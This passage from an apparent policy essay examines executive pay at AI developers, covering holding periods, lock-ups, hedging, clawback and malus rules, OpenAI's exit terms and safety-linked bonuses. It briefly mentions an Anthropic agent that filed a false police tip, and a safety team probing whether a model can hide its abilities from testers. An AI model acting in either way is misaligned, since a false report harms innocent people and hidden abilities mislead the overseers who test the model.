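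Even a perfect ten-year ban on selling shares may give an employed executive only a small personal stake in preventing a catastrophe. The safety measure in the earlier example reduced by one in two thousand the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company. To someone with $16 million in locked shares, that reduction is worth $8,000 before any discount for time. A bonus for an early product launch could easily be larger.

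### Exceptions for tax and hardship

American employees generally owe income tax when an RSU vests and the company delivers the share, whether or not they may sell it. Someone with $16 million of newly vested shares and no other money could not pay the tax without selling some, so companies usually either let employees sell some shares, or withhold some and pay the tax for them.

At a tax rate of 50%, close to the top rate in California, this exception releases half the award. If half the shares in the example are sold or withheld as they vest over four years, and the rest stay locked until year ten, pay duration falls from 8.9 to about 5.6 years. A board can avoid most of this drop by delivering the shares only in year ten, which usually postpones the income tax as well if the contract follows the tax rules.

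Exceptions for hardships such as illness or divorce are hard to write in advance. Bhagat and Romano would let executives sell a modest part of their holdings each year, which reduces the need for exceptions. A board that prefers to consider requests case by case should probably have independent directors decide them and publish the results, because the executives who ask often run the company.

### Anthropic's awards to its founders

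*Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive earned $18 million for 2025, mostly in stock and options, and that its president, Daniela Amodei, earned $16.4 million. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) gives a lower total from the later public filing. The 2026 awards are much larger. Each of the Amodeis received about 2.4 million restricted stock units in February and another 537,000 in July, along with about 1.4 million options. The other five co-founders appear to have received the same.

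Stanciuc reports that some of the RSUs depend on the Amodeis staying at the company and some on the listing. According to Gerut, the RSUs vest quarterly over several years once the company is public, provided the Amodeis remain. Private companies often set a listing condition because employees would otherwise owe tax on shares they could not easily sell. The condition also rewards executives for taking the company public, which has no obvious connection with its long-term results.

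The vesting terms probably matter little to founders this rich. At the $83 offer price, each Amodei's 2026 RSUs were worth about $244 million. Gerut puts each founder's whole stake at 231 million to 244 million shares, worth $19 billion to $20 billion at that price. A founder who resigned before any RSUs vested would forfeit shares equal to little more than 1% of that stake. The founders' horizon depends mainly on when they can and want to sell the shares they already own.

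Each Anthropic founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The seven sales add up to 23,648,646 shares, the number that Anthropic announced for all selling shareholders, so nobody else sold in the offering. Each founder sold about 1.4% of their stake. The shares they kept still give them a large interest in the company's survival. The measure that was worth $8,000 to the executive with $16 million in shares would be worth about $10 million to an Anthropic founder.

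The founders have also pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, though Gerut notes that the pledges are not legally binding. A founder who kept the pledge would have about $4 billion left at the offer price. Founders who plan to give their shares away might care less about the price, or they might care just as much because a higher price would mean a larger gift.

SpaceX tried to extend Musk's horizon much further before it listed. It granted him 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards. Gerut reports that both would pay out only if the company reached certain market values, and that one also required it to found a human colony on Mars and the other to put data centres in space. The awards may well keep Musk thinking about the distant future, but they also encourage him to take large risks to meet the targets, and they do not depend on how safely xAI builds its models.

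### Lock-ups after a listing

A lock-up bars existing shareholders from selling for a set time after a company lists. It usually lasts 180 days and is mainly meant to protect the share price from many sales at once. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reported that Anthropic considered a longer one. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), citing the prospectus, reported that the company eventually chose a staged schedule.

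| Date | Shares that holders may newly sell |
| --- | --- |
| First trading day, 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by current and former employees, consultants, and officers and directors other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the results for 2026 | About 1.7 billion |
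| Over the following year | The rest, in stages roughly every two weeks after each earnings report |

When Anthropic went public, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*). About 5,300 employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion of equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The average is roughly $44 million each, though early employees will have far more than recent ones. It is not known how many sold on the first day.

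The schedule lengthens people's horizons by about a year at most. Its largest early release of shares also comes just after an earnings report, when a good quarter would most help people who want to sell. This timing makes sense because buyers have just seen the company's accounts and insiders have less private information. But Edmans and colleagues found that executives sold soon after optimistic forecasts, so Anthropic's board has reason to watch how managers prepare the results published before each share release.

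SpaceX also staggered its lock-up. The Standard reports that the first release more than doubled the number of its publicly traded shares, and that another 12.9 billion are due to become saleable by mid-2027. Waiting to sell can cost employees money. According to The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after it listed, which hurt staff who had kept theirs.

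### Hedging and borrowing

An executive who may not sell shares can sometimes get the same result by hedging them through a bank. In one kind of hedge, the bank pays the executive a fixed return and takes the gains and losses on the shares. The executive still owns the shares and appears to have ten years of exposure, but no longer has a financial stake in their price. American securities rules require listed companies to disclose their hedging policies but allow them to permit hedging. A board that imposes a long holding period should therefore ban hedging in the award contract for the whole period, even if the executive leaves before it ends.

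An executive who borrows $8 million against $16 million of shares can spend the money now, but still loses if the shares fall, as long as the lender can pursue the executive's other assets. If the lender can take only the shares, it bears any loss once they are worth less than the debt. Either kind of loan can shorten the borrower's horizon, because the lender may demand repayment or seize the shares when the price dips. The borrower may then lose the shares permanently because of a temporary fall, and so has a strong reason to prop up the price in the short term. This is a practical concern at companies run by very rich founders. Musk, for example, has pledged Tesla shares for personal loans.

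### The price of making people wait

Most executives already have their job and much of their wealth tied to one company. They can't spread the risk as a pension fund can, so they value locked shares at less than the market price and will want more of them. Suppose the executive in the example discounts locked shares by an extra 5% for each year of waiting. With four-year vesting, the $16 million award is worth about $14.2 million to the executive. With a ban on selling until year ten, it is worth $9.8 million, and the board would have to grant about $23.1 million in shares to match the value of the four-year award. *The CEO Shareholder*, by FCLTGlobal, a non-profit that promotes long-term investing, suggests including the executive's own discount rate when calculating pay duration. This reduces the duration of the original ten-year package from 8.9 to about 8.3 years.

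Paying 44% more in shares could be worthwhile for a chief executive, whose decisions affect the whole company. It is harder to justify for thousands of engineers, and rivals may offer to pay them sooner. Colucci observes in *From Code to Compensation* that senior AI hires often require large sign-on awards with unusual vesting terms. An AI developer that is alone in insisting on a ten-year wait may lose candidates, which is one argument for investors or regulators to ask every developer to adopt the same wait.

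### Employees who resign over safety

Vesting can penalize the people whom a developer should most want to speak freely. An engineer with $10 million of shares that vest equally over four years, who decides after one year that the company is reckless, would forfeit $7.5 million by resigning. The engineer may stay and keep quiet. Executives face the same pressure, and pay that takes longer to vest makes them less likely to leave voluntarily. Boards are also less likely to force out chief executives whose pay takes longer to vest, even when the company performs badly. Long vesting could therefore protect a chief executive whom the directors ought to remove.

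Even vested shares may not be secure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose vested equity that made up most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox published them, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

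A board could avoid much of the problem by combining quick vesting with a long holding period. If the engineer's shares vested every month but could not be sold until year ten, the engineer would lose only unvested shares by resigning and would still have a reason to care about the company's future. The developer would give up some of its power to retain staff. The board could also let shares keep vesting when an employee resigns over a serious safety concern, though someone other than the employee's managers would have to judge whether the concern was genuine.

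A long holding period can also make it expensive for former employees to criticize the company. If a former employee holds $10 million of locked shares and their public warning lowers the price by 5%, they lose $500,000. Boards could let people who leave over safety sell early, but would then have to stop them from selling just before they publish a warning, when they know something the buyers don't.

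## Writing deferral and clawback terms that reach later harms

Locked shares cost an executive money only if the share price falls, so the executive loses nothing if the developer's model helps somebody defraud a million pensioners and investors don't react. Deferral and recovery terms can cover such a case because the board decides in advance which events will reduce an executive's pay. Deferral means paying part of an award years after the executive earned it. Malus cancels deferred pay that the company hasn't yet paid out, and clawback recovers pay that the executive already has. The recovered money normally goes to the company, so outsiders benefit only if the threat makes executives more careful.

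Deferral and clawback terms must specify whom they cover, what event triggers them, and whether the executive must be at fault. They must also specify how long pay can be withheld or recovered, where deferred pay is held, and who resolves disputes.

### Triggers, fault and the people covered

The main American rule is *Exchange Act Rule 10D-1*, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Effective since January 2023, it requires stock exchanges to refuse any company that lacks a policy for recovering executives' pay after an accounting restatement, a correction of published accounts. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) explains that the company must recover any excess pay its executive officers received in the three financial years before it found that it had to restate, without needing to show fault. Even officers who had nothing to do with the error must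 repay the excess. Cooley PubCo (2022), a securities law blog, quotes the SEC's explanation that Congress wanted companies to recover pay awarded by mistake, whoever made the mistake.

SpaceX and Anthropic both have to comply, since the rule does not exempt controlled companies. It has little to do with AI safety, though. If a model helped to kill thousands of people, the rule would not require the company to recover any pay unless the company also had to correct its accounts. The rule also covers only pay that depends on a financial measure such as profit or the share price. It does not cover restricted stock units that vest with time, which seems to exclude most of the Anthropic founders' 2026 awards. It probably does cover Musk's awards, which depend on SpaceX's market value.

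British bank rules come closer to what an AI developer would need. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's bank supervisor, applies them to "material risk takers", staff whose decisions can significantly change a bank's risks. Banks must be able to reduce their bonuses after misconduct or a failure of risk management, even if the accounts were correct. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) added a duty to consider cutting the pay of more senior managers too. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the test in the original proposal was whether a senior manager could reasonably be held responsible for misconduct "on their watch".

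The US Department of Justice tried a third approach in *The Criminal Division's Pilot Program Regarding Compensation Incentives and Clawbacks* (2023). It offered to cut a company's criminal fine by a dollar for every dollar of pay the company recovered from wrongdoers, or from supervisors who knew of the wrongdoing or deliberately ignored it. A company that tried in good faith to recover pay and failed could still have its fine cut by up to 25% of the amount it sought. The programme also required every company that settled a criminal case with the Criminal Division to build legal compliance into its bonus system.

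| | SEC Rule 10D-1 | UK bank rules | Justice Department programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Current and former executive officers | Material risk takers | Wrongdoers, and supervisors who knew or looked away |
| Trigger | Accounting restatement | Misconduct or failed risk management | A crime that the company is settling |
| Fault | Not needed | Reasonable to hold the person responsible | Needed |
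| Period | Three financial years before the restatement | At least four years' deferral, with clawback as a backstop | Until the settlement's term ends |
| Company's choice | Must recover, with narrow exceptions | Must consider it | May recover, for a lower fine |

Recovery without fault makes sense for a restatement because the corrected accounts show what the executive should have received. There is no such figure after an AI incident. A no-fault clause would take pay from people who could not have prevented the harm, and they would probably ask for higher pay in return. Requiring proof that an executive knew rewards staying uninformed, and deliberate ignorance is hard to prove. The British test seems the best of the three for an AI developer. It depends on the person's job, and a board can specify the relevant jobs in advance by covering anyone who may approve a training run, release a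 model or waive a safety test.

### How long the window should run

Assume that a developer has $100 million of executives' pay at risk, and that a careless decision has already made some harm inevitable. The harm surfaces after six years on average, with the same chance of surfacing in every year. The share of such harms that surface within t years is then

1 − e^(−t/6)

or 49% in four years and 81% in ten. If half of those harms trigger the clause, and the company recovers half of the money when they do, the expected penalty is $12 million with a four-year window and $20 million with a ten-year one. The last column of this table shows what happens if the company can recover 90% of the money.

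| Window | Harms that surface in time | Expected penalty, half recovered | Expected penalty, 90% recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 39% | $10 million | $18 million |
| 4 years | 49% | $12 million | $22 million |
| 7 years | 69% | $17 million | $31 million |
| 10 years | 81% | $20 million | $37 million |

A four-year window with good collection works better than a ten-year window with poor collection. All of these figures also assume that harm is certain. If the careless decision had only a 1% chance of causing harm, the expected penalty would total between $100,000 and $370,000 across everyone covered, so a launch bonus could again outweigh it.

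Gradual payment makes the deferral window even less effective. If the developer pays out a quarter of the money each year for four years, and can cancel only what it has not yet paid, it can withhold an average of 33% of the money when a harm comes to light, instead of 49%.

Britain recently loosened its deferral rules for bankers' bonuses. Its regulators used to make banks defer senior managers' bonuses for up to seven years, and the Prudential Regulation Authority also expected managers to wait another 6 to 12 months before selling deferred shares. The 2025 reform cut the minimum deferral to four years for everyone, let payments start in the first year and dropped the extra wait. It also reduced the amount deferred. Banks must now defer 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that, so the deferred part of a £1 million bonus falls from £600,000 to £468,000. If a bank does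 only what the rules require and pays the deferred part in equal yearly instalments, the average wait for the whole bonus drops from about 3 years to 1.2.

The PRA justified the change partly with its own data on how long banks take to discover the damage from a decision. About 70% of bad outcomes came to light within four years, but fewer than half within three. At least a fifth therefore came to light in the fourth year, so the harms did not surface at the steady rate assumed above, and one year's difference in the window mattered a great deal. For the other 30%, which took longer than four years, the regulators rely on banks to freeze payments during an investigation, reduce the person's other unpaid bonuses, and claw back bonuses already paid.

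Nobody has comparable data for AI. Anthropic took about two months to discover that its agent had filed a false police tip, whereas a stolen model might do its worst damage years after the theft. A developer could reasonably start with a long window and shorten it if experience showed that harms surface quickly.

### Why a longer delay can weaken incentives

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) explains why a regulator can fail by demanding the longest possible delay in pay. In the paper's model, a bank's shareholders hire a manager whose care they cannot observe. Evidence of carelessness emerges over time, so waiting tells the board more about what the manager did. But the manager is less patient than the shareholders, and waiting makes each promised dollar worth less to the manager. The shareholders choose the pay contract, and they want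 less care than society does because others bear part of the cost if the bank fails. The regulator can dictate only when the bank may pay and on what conditions.

A simplified version with assumed numbers shows the two forces at work. Suppose that the manager will receive a bonus B in year T unless a disaster has surfaced by then, that carelessness adds a probability q of a disaster, and that the manager discounts the future at 10% a year. Being careless costs the manager, in today's money,

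q × B × e^(−0.1T) × (1 − e^(−T/6))

Leaving q aside, this comes to 33 cents per dollar of bonus if the manager waits four years, 35 cents for six, 30 cents for ten and 13 cents for twenty. Beyond about six years, the manager's impatience outweighs what the board learns by waiting. Moving the payment date from year six to year twenty would cut the penalty for carelessness by more than half, unless the board raised the bonus.

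Whether deferral raises the bonus depends on the manager's alternatives. If the manager could easily get a job elsewhere, the package must still be worth as much as before, so the board has to promise a larger sum to make up for the delay, and the manager then has more to lose. This is why Hoffmann and colleagues find that moderate deferral reliably increases care only when the manager's outside options are good enough. If those options are poor, the result depends on how quickly evidence arrives. Very long deferral always backfires in the model because care becomes so expensive to induce that shareholders settle for less of it. Von Thadden (2019), who discussed the paper at the London School of Economics, compares deferral rules to a tax on what shareholders and the manager gain from their contract.

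Senior AI staff have excellent outside options, which favours moderate deferral. They can also insist on salary, which a board cannot withhold, instead of a bonus. The PRA expected its shorter deferral periods to encourage banks to pay more in bonuses and less in fixed salary, which implies that the old rules had encouraged the opposite.

### Where the money waits

Recovering money from someone who has spent it or can afford good lawyers is slow. Companies told the Justice Department that suing to recover pay can cost more than it brings in, and that some countries protect employees' pay even after a criminal conviction. According to the department's *Report on the Pilot Program Regarding Compensation Incentives and Clawbacks*, three companies had earned lower fines by the programme's halfway point: the chemicals producer Albemarle, the software company SAP and TD Bank. All three had withheld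 unpaid bonuses, and SAP still had to defend its decision to withhold them in court. None had recovered money already paid to an employee.

The programme's three-year term ended in March 2026. In the same week, the department replaced its divisions' separate enforcement policies with a single one. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) describes rewards for companies that report their own crimes, cooperate and put things right. It is unclear whether the specific credit for recovering pay still exists.

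State wage laws may also limit clawbacks, according to a law firm's client note on JD Supra. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally forbids employers to take back wages they have already paid. A developer there has good reason to defer paying the executive until the clawback period ends.

Wells Fargo is the best-known case of a large company clawing back a substantial amount of executive pay. Under pressure to meet sales targets, the American bank's staff had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. In September 2016, a week after senators publicly questioned chief executive John Stumpf, the independent directors announced that he would give up $41 million of unvested shares and that Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network, would lose $19 million. The following April, the directors cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's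 options and made Stumpf return $28 million that the bank had already paid him.

Only a fifth of that roughly $135 million had already been paid out and had to be recovered. The directors could cancel the rest. But they were discouragingly slow to act. The board's own investigation traced the sales abuses back to 2002, and the *Los Angeles Times* reported on them in 2013, yet the directors took the money only after a public scandal, when it was far too late to reach pay from the early years.

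If deferred pay is held in the developer's own shares, an accident that bankrupts the company also wipes out the shares, leaving nothing for a malus clause to cancel. A board could hold part of the pay in government bonds in an outside trust, which would keep its value and could go to victims if the contract allowed it. Executives would then be less exposed to the share price in ordinary years, but they would still have deferred pay to lose after an accident that bankrupts the company, when shareholders' losses are capped at the company's value.

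### What happened when companies adopted such terms

In *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, Anastasia Kleymenova and İrem Tuna studied British banks before and after the country introduced its pay rules in 2009 and 2010. The banks' contribution to risk in the financial system fell relative to that of companies outside the rules, and more chief executives left voluntarily. The fall in risk is encouraging because this risk largely harms outsiders, and studies of vesting dates did not measure that kind of harm. But it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from deferral, because the rules changed several features of pay at once and arrived just after a financial crisis, when supervisors were tightening many other rules.

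Esa Jokivuolle, Jussi Keppo and Xuchuan Yuan examined two of those features, bonus caps and deferral, separately in a theoretical model fitted to data on American banks. They concluded that a tight cap would reduce risk-taking more dependably than deferral. A cap removes the reward for an extreme success, while deferral only postpones it. An AI executive who expects a successful gamble to multiply the share price by ten may be willing to wait four years for the money.

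Executives can also avoid the trigger without becoming more careful. Before the SEC rule made clawbacks compulsory, many American companies had adopted them voluntarily, usually for misstated accounts. Lilian Chan and three co-authors found in a 2015 paper that these companies then made less use of accounting entries to make their profits look better. Their managers changed business decisions instead, such as by cutting research spending, and the total amount of earnings management did not fall. Profitability rose at first, but the gain reversed after about three years. Because the companies chose to adopt the clauses, this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would give, but the response is easy to believe, since cancelling a research project doesn't trigger a clause that applies to restatements.

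A clause that penalised AI executives for reported incidents would encourage the same kind of substitution. They could report fewer incidents, keep fewer logs, or license a risky model to another company so that any accident happened there instead.

### A sample trigger, tested on a disputed case

The following draft tries to deal with these problems. The thresholds are only illustrations.

> If a serious incident involving a model the company trained occurs within ten years of an award, the company shall suspend all unpaid parts of that award. An independent panel shall estimate the probability that the incident would not have happened without the model. It shall also decide whether the executive approved, or should have prevented, a failure to take the precautions expected of a careful developer. If so, the executive forfeits a percentage of the award equal to that probability. If the company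 failed to keep or disclose the records the panel needs, the panel shall set the percentage at 100 for any executive responsible for that failure. A serious incident is one that kills at least ten people, causes at least $100 million of damage, or involves the theft of a frontier model's weights.

Suppose a chief executive shortens misuse testing from eight weeks to two so that a model can launch in 2027. In 2032, attackers disable a hospital network and fifteen patients die. The attackers had used the company's model, a rival's free model and a hired expert. The company argues that they would have succeeded without its model. The panel estimates a 40% chance that they would have failed without it.

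Under the draft, an executive with $10 million of unpaid awards loses $4 million if the panel estimates a 40% chance that the model caused the deaths. If the clause instead required proof that the model more likely than not caused them, the executive would lose nothing. At an estimate of 60%, the executive would lose $6 million under the draft and all $10 million under the all-or-nothing standard. Lawyers on both sides would then concentrate on whether the estimate falls just above or below 50%, because the full $10 million would depend on it. Under the proportional rule, every ten percentage points changes the penalty by $1 million, so there is less to gain from fighting over any single piece of evidence.

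A second dispute concerns the testing, since six more weeks of it might have revealed nothing. The draft's standard is whether a careful developer would have done the tests, because nobody could say with any confidence five years later what they would have shown. Some executives will therefore lose pay over a shortcut that made no difference, and others will keep theirs after a disaster that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. That is probably a fair tradeoff, since executives can control whether they take shortcuts.

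The sentence about records is meant to stop an executive from profiting from confusion. But it gives nobody a reason to look for small incidents that fall below the threshold, such as the false police tip. A board could add a modest fixed penalty for reporting any incident late, which would be much easier to apply because it involves no argument about causation.

The panel should sit outside the company. Directors have reason not to find their own chief executive careless, because victims could use that finding in lawsuits. At SpaceX, they would also be judging the man whose votes elect them. The award contract could name the panel's members, or an outside body that appoints them, before anyone knows what the incident will be. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust might be a suitable body.

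Shareholders and journalists can check such terms only if companies publish them. American companies must now disclose the pay of their chief executive, finance chief and, in most cases, at least three other top earners. The SEC (2026) proposed in November to require this only for the chief executive and finance chief. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the present rules still apply, and that if the SEC adopted the change in 2027, companies would not have to follow it until their 2029 shareholder statements. A developer could then stop disclosing the pay of its head of research, who may do more than the finance chief to decide how safe a model is.

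### OpenAI's exit terms

Recovery terms give a company power over people who know its secrets. OpenAI had such power until 2024, under terms unrelated to harm. Its employees held units that entitled them to a share of future profits. When they left, the company gave them 60 days to sign a general release, and the paperwork stated that those who did not sign could lose even their vested units. The release, which Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI and from revealing that this ban existed.

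In May 2024, days after revealing the terms, Vox published company documents that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' units. OpenAI could exclude those employees from tender offers, the occasional sales a private company arranges so that staff can cash out their holdings. It could therefore have let a critic keep their units but made them nearly impossible to sell. Chief executive Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it, though his signature was on some of the documents that created the powers.

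OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it may still have discouraged people from speaking, because employees could not know that the company would back down and those who had signed could not warn others. Within days of the first article, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless it bound both sides. It later said that former staff could sell in tender offers on the same terms as current staff.

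Those were a company's own promises, which it could revise. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, goes further by forbidding large AI developers to use contracts or retaliation to stop staff who work on critical safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It does not protect every employee or give anyone a general right to criticise their employer in public.

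A clawback clause for AI incidents should therefore list its triggers completely and leave out any catch-all such as "conduct harmful to the company", which a board could apply to a whistleblower. It should also state that criticism, refusing to sign a release and reporting to a regulator are never triggers. The Department of Justice took a similar precaution in its programme, warning that a company which pursued only whistleblowers might be acting in bad faith. The hardest case is an employee who leaks confidential test results to show that a model is dangerous. The company will call this a breach of security, which may well be a listed trigger. The contract therefore needs to distinguish between giving evidence to a regulator and giving the model's weights to a stranger.

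## Tying executive pay to safety measures

Safety-linked pay depends on a safety measure or on the board's judgment of safety performance. It can reward or penalise executives every year, even when nothing goes wrong, whereas clawback and malus clauses take effect only after someone discovers harm. Oil, mining and aircraft companies have tried safety-linked pay, and their experience shows how it can fail.

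### Choosing a measure and its weight

An input measure counts precautions, such as the proportion of new models that went through every planned test before release. An outcome measure counts harm, such as injuries or security breaches. Executives control inputs more directly, but a company can complete every planned test and still release a dangerous model if the tests were poor. Outcomes are closer to what outsiders care about, but they depend partly on luck. A board can also rely on its own judgment, which can account for events that no formula anticipated but also gives executives an opportunity to persuade the directors in their favor.

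The board then has to decide how the measure affects the payment. Suppose that an executive has a target bonus of $2 million, earns a profit score of 150%, and fails completely on safety:

- with a weight of 20% on safety and 80% on profit: 0.8 × 150% × $2 million = $2.4 million
- with a safety multiplier that can halve a bonus based on profit: 0.5 × 150% × $2 million = $1.5 million
- with a safety threshold that the executive must pass to receive anything: zero

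Under the 20% weight, the executive fails on safety and still earns more than the target bonus. A threshold prevents this, but directors who would have to cancel the whole bonus may be reluctant to find that the executive failed. An executive who misses the threshold in January also has no more bonus to lose that year. A multiplier seems a reasonable compromise.

A board could instead use safety measures to decide how many shares an executive receives from a long-term award. Such awards are usually larger than bonuses and leave more time for problems to surface, but the board has to set targets years ahead. Noah Kaplan of the pay consultancy FW Cook, interviewed for Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*, says setting multi-year goals is already hard with conventional measures such as profit. A board could fix the size of the award now and choose new safety tests each year.

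### Transocean's "best year"

In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the offshore drilling contractor Transocean, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees, and causing an enormous oil spill. A year later, Transocean told shareholders that by its statistical measures 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our company's history" (Barr, 2011, *Bonuses come first at Transocean*).

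Safety made up 25% of the executives' annual bonus. Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011) explains that this part depended equally on two numbers. The incident rate was the number of recordable injuries, illnesses and deaths per 200,000 hours worked. The severity rate gave each incident points for the harm it could have done, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death:

severity rate = total severity points × 200,000 / hours worked

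A death therefore raised the incident rate by no more than an injury that needed stitches. Each death added 30 points to the severity total, so even if all nine were counted separately, they made up only 270 of the fleet's 7,133 points in 2010, less than 4%. Roughly 70 more people would have had to die before the formula paid nothing for the severity rate. Spilled oil was not included in either the incident rate or the severity rate.

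The incident rate narrowly missed its target and the severity rate beat its target, so the formula would have paid 115% of the target payout for safety. The chief executive recommended paying nothing for the incident rate because of the deaths. The pay committee agreed, but it still paid the full amount for the severity rate, which made up half of the safety measure.

| Year | Incident rate | Severity rate | Deaths counted | What the committee decided |
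| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 0.86 | 34.0 | 2 | Nothing for safety; bonuses averaged 87.4% of target |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 | No bonus at all |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 | 67.4% of target for safety; bonuses were 44.8% of target |

The company's executives lost their entire bonus after four deaths in 2009, but they received a bonus for 2010 despite nine deaths and a vast oil spill that year. They earned all of the 2010 bonus for safety and a business software project, because the company missed its targets for cash flow and new rigs.

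Even the claim of a record safety year depended on a change of method. The severity rate was lower in 2008 than in 2010 until Transocean recalculated the 2008 figure under its newer rules, which raised it from 34.0 to 43.5. The managers responsible for a rig also scored the severity of its incidents, subject to company review. According to a letter from Transocean (2011), SEC staff pressed for an explanation, especially of how the Deepwater Horizon's severity rate compared with those of about 120 other rigs. By then the executives had promised their safety bonuses, about $250,000, to the victims' families (SkyTruth, *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim's Families*, 2011).

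### Mining companies, Boeing and Microsoft

Many mining companies attach a fatality condition to executives' bonuses, which reduces or cancels the safety part after a death at work. Boards have gone further after disasters. BHP's chief executive received no annual bonus after the Samarco dam collapse in Brazil killed 19 people in 2015, and Vale suspended its executives' bonuses within days of the 2019 Brumadinho dam collapse, which killed 270. A fatality condition is hard to manipulate because deaths are hard to conceal, but it covers only deaths, and usually only those at work.

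Other pay can outweigh a penalty, as it did at Rio Tinto. In 2020, the company blew up ancient Aboriginal rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Australia to reach iron ore. The blast injured nobody, so a pay condition tied to deaths would not have applied. The board cut the bonuses of three executives by about £4 million, and all three left after investors objected that this was too little. The chief executive's total pay for the year still rose by about a fifth, because earlier share awards paid out.

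Boeing changed its annual bonuses after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024. Financial results had determined 75% of the bonus, and safety and quality had shared the other 25% with other operational goals. Safety was therefore already part of the bonus when workers left out the bolts that should have held the panel. Boeing raised the weight of safety and quality to 60% in its commercial aircraft division. Its other divisions kept the 75% financial weight but reserved the remaining 25% for safety and quality. In October 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing build more 737s each month, which suggests that quality had improved. But the regulator had also capped production and put more inspectors in the factories, so it is hard to tell whether the bonus plan helped.

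Microsoft's case is the closest to AI because it concerns attackers who exploit software. After Chinese hackers read American officials' email through its systems in 2023, the company set up the Secure Future Initiative, which its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* describes as an effort to focus its strategy on cybersecurity. Chief executive Satya Nadella asked for a smaller bonus for the year to June 2024 and received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have received. The company's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that from the following year a third of each senior executive's individual performance score would depend on cybersecurity.

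*Satya Nadella's wage reaches US$96 million as Microsoft shares rise* reports that Nadella's bonus for the 2025 financial year was $9.56 million, with scores of 117% for financial results and about 152% for operational performance. These figures are consistent with a 30% weight for the operational score. If security determined a third of that score, it accounted for roughly $1.1 million of the bonus, or a little over 1% of his total pay. In July 2025, weeks after the financial year ended, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations. The operational score covered much more than security, so the high result may have been fair, but outsiders have little way to check. Nadella's total pay fell by about 6% the next year, to $90.6 million. *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that weaker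 Xbox revenue reduced his cash bonus.

### Does safety-linked pay work?

The broadest evidence covers pay tied to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, which include workplace safety. In *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (2023), Shira Cohen, Igor Kadach and colleagues studied several thousand listed companies in 21 countries. The share that tied executive pay to ESG goals rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021. Companies that did so later improved their environmental and social performance, but not their financial performance. This is mildly encouraging for outsiders, but the pay goals may not have caused the improvement, because companies choose when to adopt them. A board that had already decided to cut pollution, for example, might change the pay plan as part of that decision.

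Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita are much more sceptical in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), which examines the pay plans of the S&P 100, a group of very large American companies. The plans typically rewarded only some aspects of the welfare of a few stakeholder groups, which could draw effort away from everyone else. In almost all cases, outsiders could not tell whether the goals demanded real improvement or simply gave executives extra pay. Both papers could be right, since the average plan may do some good even if many plans only raise pay. Of Bebchuk and Tallarita's two criticisms, the one about disclosure matters more for AI, where outsiders know even less about what a good result would look like.

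There is little direct evidence on whether tying executive pay to safety reduces injuries. Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found that American workplaces had more injuries when their companies barely met analysts' profit forecasts, which suggests that managers save money at workers' expense when a target is within reach. That is a reason to offset pressure from profit targets, but it does not show that a safety bonus would work. Bonuses based on injury counts may also discourage people from reporting injuries. In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office found only two studies that had tested for this effect in schemes for ordinary workers. Neither detected it, although experts the office consulted believed it happens.

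Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a general explanation for such side effects in 1991. They showed that when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, stronger rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest. Suppose a safety team has 60 working days. It could fix 60 minor faults that an auditor has listed, or spend the whole time investigating whether a new model can hide its abilities from testers. If the head of safety earns $5,000 for every fault fixed, choosing the investigation means giving up $300,000 in bonuses. A fixed salary would leave the choice to the team's judgment, and Holmström and Milgrom concluded that this is sometimes the best contract an employer can offer.

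### What quiet years reveal about catastrophes

Outcome measures work best for harms that happen often. Suppose that a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. A board that thinks its company is equally likely to be either then sees ten years without a catastrophe. The probability that the company is careful becomes

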